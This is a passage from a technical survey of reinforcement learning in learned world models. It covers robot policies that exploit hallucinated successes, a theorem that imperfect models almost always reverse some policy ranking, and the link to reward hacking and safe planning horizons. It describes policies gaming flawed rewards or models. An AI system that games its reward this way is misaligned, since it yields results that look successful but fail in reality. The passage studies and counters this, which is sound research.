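
Multiplying the reward by $1-\alpha H$ has no effect if the false success is the only success in the group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the one nonzero reward, so the advantage is about 2.5 whether that reward is 1 or 0.2. This matters most for hard tasks, where the policy seldom succeeds. Offline control methods subtract their penalties from the reward, so they can push a doubtful success below a genuine failure, which multiplying by $1-\alpha H$ cannot do as long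 as $\alpha$ is at most 1.

On three LIBERO suites, *HaWMPO* averaged a success rate of 63.7 per cent, compared with 48.7 for the original policy and 60.9 for a reproduction of WoVR without the world-model update. It beat that reproduction by 8.0 points on one suite and 2.6 on another, but trailed it by 2.4 on the third. With $\alpha = 1$, it would have led by 2.2 points on the third suite. Differences of two or three points mean little here, since the success rate without the estimator varied between 49.6 and 54.2 per cent during training on one suite. On a physical G1 robot, *HaWMPO* succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy.

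### When the model is too inaccurate to give rewards

*Dream to Remember* limits how far the policy can exploit the world model's errors. The main policy, which turns random noise into actions, stays frozen, and reinforcement learning trains only a small steering module that chooses the noise. When this training happens in the world model, the system also penalises the module for straying from the actions the frozen policy would choose on its own. The paper's stated reason is that the module might otherwise find noise "that the model rewards but the robot does not".

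The rewards come from the frozen success classifiers, one per task. The researchers trained each classifier on states from the demonstrations, using those after the task's completion as positive examples and a sample of the others as negative ones. Each imagined step classified as a success earns a reward of 1. The rollout ends once the classifier's confidence in success exceeds 90 per cent, so the module can't keep collecting reward after finishing.

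This worked where the world model had been trained on the robot's own play data. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the module learned eight tasks in sequence entirely inside the world model, and average success rose from 63.7 to 74.8 per cent. On a physical Franka arm, average success across three tasks was 30 points higher than with the original policy, with 20 trials per task.

For a third set of tasks, LIBERO-90, the researchers used A2World, a general world model that had not trained on those tasks. To check first whether it was accurate enough, they trained one set of policies to imitate real demonstrations and another to imitate the world model's replays of the same demonstrations. The policies trained on real demonstrations succeeded 74.9 per cent of the time, and those trained on the replays only 19.6 per cent. On tasks that A2World had trained on, the two success rates were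 within a few percentage points of each other.

They therefore chose not to train a reward model for A2World. The module learned new tasks in the benchmark itself, using the benchmark's success signal, and the world model only helped it retain earlier ones. A2World generated rollouts of an old task, and a penalty kept the module's choices in those states close to what they had been before. This rehearsal involves no reward, so the module can't be rewarded for a hallucinated success. The generated states were too inaccurate to learn a new task from, but rehearsing on them reduced the module's loss on previously learned tasks from 78.3 points to 8.3.

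### Which part adapts

| System | What adapts to the model's errors | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | The rollouts, through the temperature | Fixed rule: 1 per step survived |
| WoVR | The rollouts, through keyframe starts, and the world model, through one update | Success classifier, with no reported retraining |
| *HaWMPO* | The policy's trust in the reward | Separate reward model, multiplied by $1-\alpha H$ |
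| *Dream to Remember*, in imagination | The policy, which must stay close to the original | Frozen success classifiers |
| *Dream to Remember*, LIBERO-90 | The role of the world model, reduced to rehearsal | The benchmark |

In Shooter, Talvitie trained the reward model on hallucinated states labelled with real outcomes. None of the three robot systems reports doing this. *Dream to Remember* freezes its classifiers, which rules it out. *HaWMPO* does not explain how it trained its reward model. *WoVR* describes no such step for its main classifier. Its formula for the alternative that grades progress uses the same symbol for the training images as the paper uses elsewhere for generated ones, so the source of those images is unclear.

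The hallucination estimator in *HaWMPO* comes closest, because it learns by comparing generated frames with what really followed. But its labels measure how similar the frames are, not whether the task succeeded. A wrong shadow on the table, which doesn't affect the outcome, could therefore raise the score more than a gripper drawn one centimetre too far to the left, which could turn a miss into a success.

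This system already has the data needed for Talvitie's method. The researchers ran the world model on recorded actions from both successful and failed trajectories, so they could label each generated segment with the recorded outcome and train the reward model on the pairs. A single image would not be enough to tell a false success from a real one, as with an intact target after a hit in Shooter, so the reward model would also need the actions and the earlier frames. The hallucination estimator already receives both.

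## A three-state example: when a wrong model reverses the ranking of policies

A robot that learns in a world model to grasp beside the cup may do worse in reality than it did before training. This can happen even when the reward function is the same in the model and in reality, because the new policy scores higher than the old one in the model but lower in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation by such reversals and proves that they can rarely be avoided entirely when the model is wrong.

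### An ordinal definition

Fix the states, actions, starting probabilities, reward function and discount factor. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the transition model is $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

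Usually $T$ is the real environment and $T'$ the learned model. The definition depends only on the order of the policies' values, so a model that doubles every value is harmless, but a model with tiny value errors is harmful if those errors swap two policies in the ranking.

The results exclude *trivial* models, in which all policies have the same value, and pairs of *equivalent* models, which rank all policies in the same order.

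### Three states and two actions

In the paper's example, the agent starts in state 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and earns 1 for every step it spends in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so no return can exceed 10. The table gives the real probabilities of moving to states 0, 1 and 2.

| Current state | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
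| 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

Action A tends to lead to the rewarding state and action B away from it. Always choosing A is worth 5.70. Always choosing B is worth $1/3 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.23$, because the agent starts in state 0 a third of the time and is there with probability 0.1 at every later step.

The paper compares this environment with four wrong models, using policies that choose A with the same probability in every state. In the first model, both actions have the same effect, so the model is trivial. The second mixes the real probabilities with a uniform distribution, so each entry is 0.7 times the real one plus 0.1. The other two, found by random search, are exploitable. One reverses the ranking only among policies that choose A less than about 30 per cent of the time, and the other reverses it among all the policies.

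If a model has learned the two actions the wrong way round, perhaps because someone swapped their labels in the data, it also completely reverses the ranking of policies.

| Transition model | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 5.70 | 1.23 |
| Both actions alike | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Blended with chance | 4.85 | 1.86 |
| Actions swapped | 1.23 | 5.70 |

The planner chooses B with the swapped model and loses 4.47. It still chooses A with the blended model, even though both values are wrong.

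### A reversal that is easy to miss

The paper classes the blended model as equivalent to the environment, which is true for policies that choose A with the same probability in every state. The model also correctly ranks all eight policies that take one fixed action in each state. But it reverses the ranking of some policies that choose at random with probabilities that differ between states.

Policy X chooses B in state 1 and A elsewhere. Policy Y chooses B in state 2 with probability 0.95 and A otherwise. In the environment, X is worth 4.50 and Y is worth 4.37, but in the blended model, X is worth 4.00 and Y is worth 4.04.

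Choosing B lowers the chance of a reward on the next step by 0.4 in state 1 and by only 0.3 in state 2. But after choosing B in state 2, the agent tends to stay there and will probably choose B again. The blended model understates this later loss because its random component sends the agent to each state with probability 1/3, as a new start would. The model therefore ranks policies exactly as the real environment would with a discount factor of 0.63 instead of 0.9, which shortens the effective horizon from 10 steps to 2.7.

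### Why most wrong models reverse something

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* first proves that every pair of models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable on the set of all non-stationary policies, whose choices may change over time.

If the best or worst policies differ between the two models, the models already rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, some policy is best in both models and another is worst in both. The proof mixes these two by tossing a weighted coin at the start to decide which to follow. In each model, any other policy has the same value as some such mixture. If a policy matches a mixture with 60 per cent of the best policy in one model and 40 per cent in the other, it beats the 50 per cent mixture in the first model and loses to it in the second. The models avoid such a reversal only if the percentages match for every policy,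 in which case the models are equivalent.

Most agents use stationary policies, which always choose each action with the same probability in the same state. The main result for stationary policies is that every pair of models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning a policy and all policies with sufficiently close action probabilities.

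The result covers the set of all stationary policies. Restricting this set to nearly deterministic policies, or to policies whose value is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best, does not help, because each restricted set still contains an open set. In the second case, however, a reversal can reduce the value obtained by at most $\varepsilon$ if the set is defined by the policies' values in the environment.

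The gradient of the value is the direction in which a small change to the policy's probabilities raises the value fastest. If the gradients for the two models point in opposite directions, a small step along one of them improves the policy in one model and worsens it in the other. The two models then rank the policies before and after the step in opposite orders.

The gradients don't have to be exactly opposite. If they are (2, 1) in one model and (1, 2) in the other, a small step in the direction (1, −1) raises the first value and lowers the second by the same amount. Some step will raise one value and lower the other unless the gradients point the same way.

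Avoiding every reversal therefore requires the gradients to point the same way throughout the open set. The rest of the proof shows that the models are then equivalent. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so this agreement in direction extends from the open set to all policies. The policies that share a given value in one model form a connected set, and the value in the other model is constant on that set. The value in one model is thus an increasing function of the value in the other, so both models rank all policies alike.

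### Finite sets of policies

The theorem does not apply to a planner that compares only a fixed, finite list of policies, because such a list contains no open set. For such lists, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that any reward function has a substitute that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by treating two unequal policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their theorem needs and shows that there is no equivalent guarantee for transition models.

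The counterexample has two states and two actions. The reward is 1 for action A in the first state and for action B in the second, and 0 otherwise. The list of policies contains one that always earns the reward, one that never does, and one that always chooses A. Under any transition model, their values are $1/(1-\gamma)$, 0 and something in between. All models are therefore equivalent on this list, and none can differ from the environment in the milder way that the theorem for rewards guarantees.

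This list of policies is safe for a planner, so the counterexample rules out a general theorem but does not reveal a danger. Other lists are unsafe, such as "always A" and "always B" with the swapped model. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite lists allow a model to differ from the environment without reversing the ranking of any two policies.

### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

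The definition follows Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A reward for the attic alone ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, reversing the true ranking. A reward for the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking of two choices of rooms, but it gives the same value to some choices that the true reward distinguishes.

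They also proved that on any set containing an open set, two reward functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent are hackable. Their proof uses the linearity of a policy's value in the reward, so that doubling every reward doubles the value. The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the result for models needed the gradient argument, which covers both cases.

Every instance of model exploitation can also be turned into one of reward hacking. Suppose $\pi$ has a higher return than $\pi'$ in the real environment but a lower return in the wrong model. We can keep the real environment and define a new reward for each state and action as the discounted number of times $\pi'$ takes that action in that state, minus the same count for $\pi$. Under this new reward, $\pi'$ ranks above $\pi$, reversing the ranking under the original reward.

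With the swapped model, $\pi$ is "always A" and $\pi'$ is "always B". The new reward is negative for A and positive for B in every state. In state 0, for example, it is −5.70 for A and 1.23 for B. No designer would write such a reward function, and constructing it requires knowing the reversed pair in advance. The result therefore links the two failures formally, but it doesn't make them the same in practice.

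### When the reward function makes model errors harmless

The reverse construction is not always possible. Suppose one reward function pays 1 for action A, another pays 1 for action B, and the policies are "always A" and "always B". The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders. But no change to the transition model can do so, because neither the reward nor the policies depend on the state. The value of any such policy is

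$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_a R(a)\,\pi(a),$$

which contains no transition probabilities. In the three-state example with a reward for choosing A, "always A" would be worth 10 even in the swapped model.

Both conditions are necessary. If the reward is still for choosing A, a policy that chooses A in state 0 and B elsewhere earns 1 for every step in state 0, so it is worth 2.68 in the environment and 3.00 in the blended model. A policy that chooses A with probability 0.28 everywhere is worth 2.80 in both. The blended model therefore reverses the ranking of these two policies, even though the reward still does not depend on the state.

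In the five-cell corridor, the reward function alone determines whether the faulty transition reverses a ranking. In the model, "always up" beats "always down" only under the reward function that assigns reward to the impossible strip.

The definition covers this case if the impossible strip counts as one of the states, but the inevitability theorem does not, because it assumes that every state is reachable. The theorem shows that wrong models generally reverse some ranking even without impossible states, but it does not show which reward functions are safe on the impossible states that a particular model produces.

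### How much a reversal matters

The blended model is exploitable, but a planner that finds the best policy in it chooses "always A", which is also the best policy in reality. The model reverses the ranking of X and Y, but the planner chooses neither. A model is exploitable if it reverses the ranking of any two policies in the set, however small the reversal and whether or not an optimiser would ever encounter it.

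Skalse and colleagues raise the same objection to their own definition, which they call "arguably too strict", and stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. They note that a policy with a low score under the substitute reward and a high true value is usually no threat, because optimisation is unlikely to find it. For example, solving climate change would have a high true value, but an agent learning to wash dishes will not learn to do it.

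Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose defining hacking by the result of optimisation. They count a substitute reward as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs if optimising that substitute earns less true reward than the base policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions such correlations as a possible refinement for transition models. A corresponding test would compare the policy trained in the model with the controller already in use, and the blended model would pass it regardless of the controller.

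Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), three of the five people who proved the theorem, also worked on a repair. In *RENEW*, they expect exploitation to be concentrated in practice where the model is uncertain because it has seen little data. They show people two imagined rollouts from such places, ask which is more realistic, and adjust the model to make that rollout more likely. People should not judge which rollout does the task better, since they might prefer one that reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall.

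In 10×10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, or to 93.2 per cent if the starting points were random. A program that knew the true transitions made the comparisons. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty, not whether planning improved. The method also depends on the model being more uncertain where it is wrong, which might not be the case in narrow-view Shooter.

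### The tight simulation lemma

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$ to separate large reversals from negligible ones. Two models are *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if, for some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the value of $\pi$ exceeds that of $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in one model and falls below it by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other. In the blended model, the value of Y exceeds that of X by only 0.04, so this pair would not count at a tolerance of 0.1.

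To rule out large reversals, we need a bound on the error in the model's estimate of a policy's value. The standard simulation lemma gives a loose bound. Lobel and Parr tighten it by tracking the overlap, the share of probability that the model and the environment still have in common.

Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in a single step, which is half the L1 error. Each step preserves at least $1-\delta$ of the overlap between the model's state distribution and the true one, so the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. The standard argument instead adds $\delta$ at each step. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the standard argument shows that at most 100 per cent of the probability is misplaced after 100 steps and at most 200 per cent after 200, while the overlap argument lowers these limits to 63 and 87 per cent.

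For rewards between 0 and 1 and a correct reward function, adding up the discounted effects gives

$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; B = h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}, \qquad h=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $h$ is the effective horizon. The bound is tight when the agent stays in a state with a reward of 1 per step in the environment, but in the model moves with probability $\delta$ at each step to a state with a reward of 0 that it can never leave. The two values then differ by exactly $B$.

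### The safe horizon

Suppose two policies are reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction. The errors in their two values must then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Neither error can exceed $B$, so such a reversal is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving for the effective horizon gives the longest one with this guarantee:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

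If $1/(1-\gamma) \le H(\varepsilon,\delta)$, the models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable on any set of policies. The table lists the *safe horizon* $H(\varepsilon,\delta)$, in steps, for two error levels.

| Tolerated reversal | Up to 1% of probability misplaced per step | Up to 0.01% misplaced per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 32 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 |

A model that is a hundred times more accurate allows planning only about ten times as far ahead. With a tolerance of 1, the model with 1 per cent error is safe for discount factors up to about 0.91, and the model with 0.01 per cent error is safe up to about 0.99.

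The formula is also tight. Suppose one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, the other has a 1 per cent chance per step of losing the reward forever, and the model confuses the two. With an effective horizon of 11, the true values are 11 for the safe action and 10 for the risky one. The model swaps these values, so it ranks the risky action higher by exactly 1, and a longer horizon would increase this gap.

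Most models are not as bad as the theorem's worst case. Of the two exploitable models in the three-state example, the one with the larger error ($\delta = 0.81$) reverses the ranking of policies by at most 0.66, while the other ($\delta = 0.64$) reverses it by up to 4.35. The theorem rules out only reversals above 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. As in the standard lemma, only the range of the rewards matters, so $H$ is the same whether the reward function makes every model error harmless or harmful. In narrow-view Shooter, where $\delta$ is close to 1, the safe horizon is about $1+\varepsilon$ steps, whatever reward the malformed explosion gets.

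### Planning less far ahead

When a model is too inaccurate for the task's horizon, planning with a lower discount factor than the task's own can produce better policies, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, and estimated the models from small samples. The best discount factor for planning could be well below 0.99, and it tended to rise with the amount of data.

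Their explanation depends on a fixed reward function. If the agent maximizes only the next reward, the same policy is best under every transition model, barring ties. As the discount factor rises, more policies become optimal under at least one transition model. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies, provided that at least one state does not offer the highest reward. With a longer horizon, errors in the model can therefore lead to a wider range of policies, much as a more flexible statistical model can fit more of the noise in its data.

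A shorter horizon has its own cost, because the agent may neglect late rewards. Jiang and colleagues limit the loss from this neglect to

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{task}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{task}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 when the task's is 0.99 could therefore lose up to 90 times the maximum reward, out of a possible 100, even with a perfect model. The safe horizon does not account for this loss, because it is based on comparing the model and the environment at the same discount factor.
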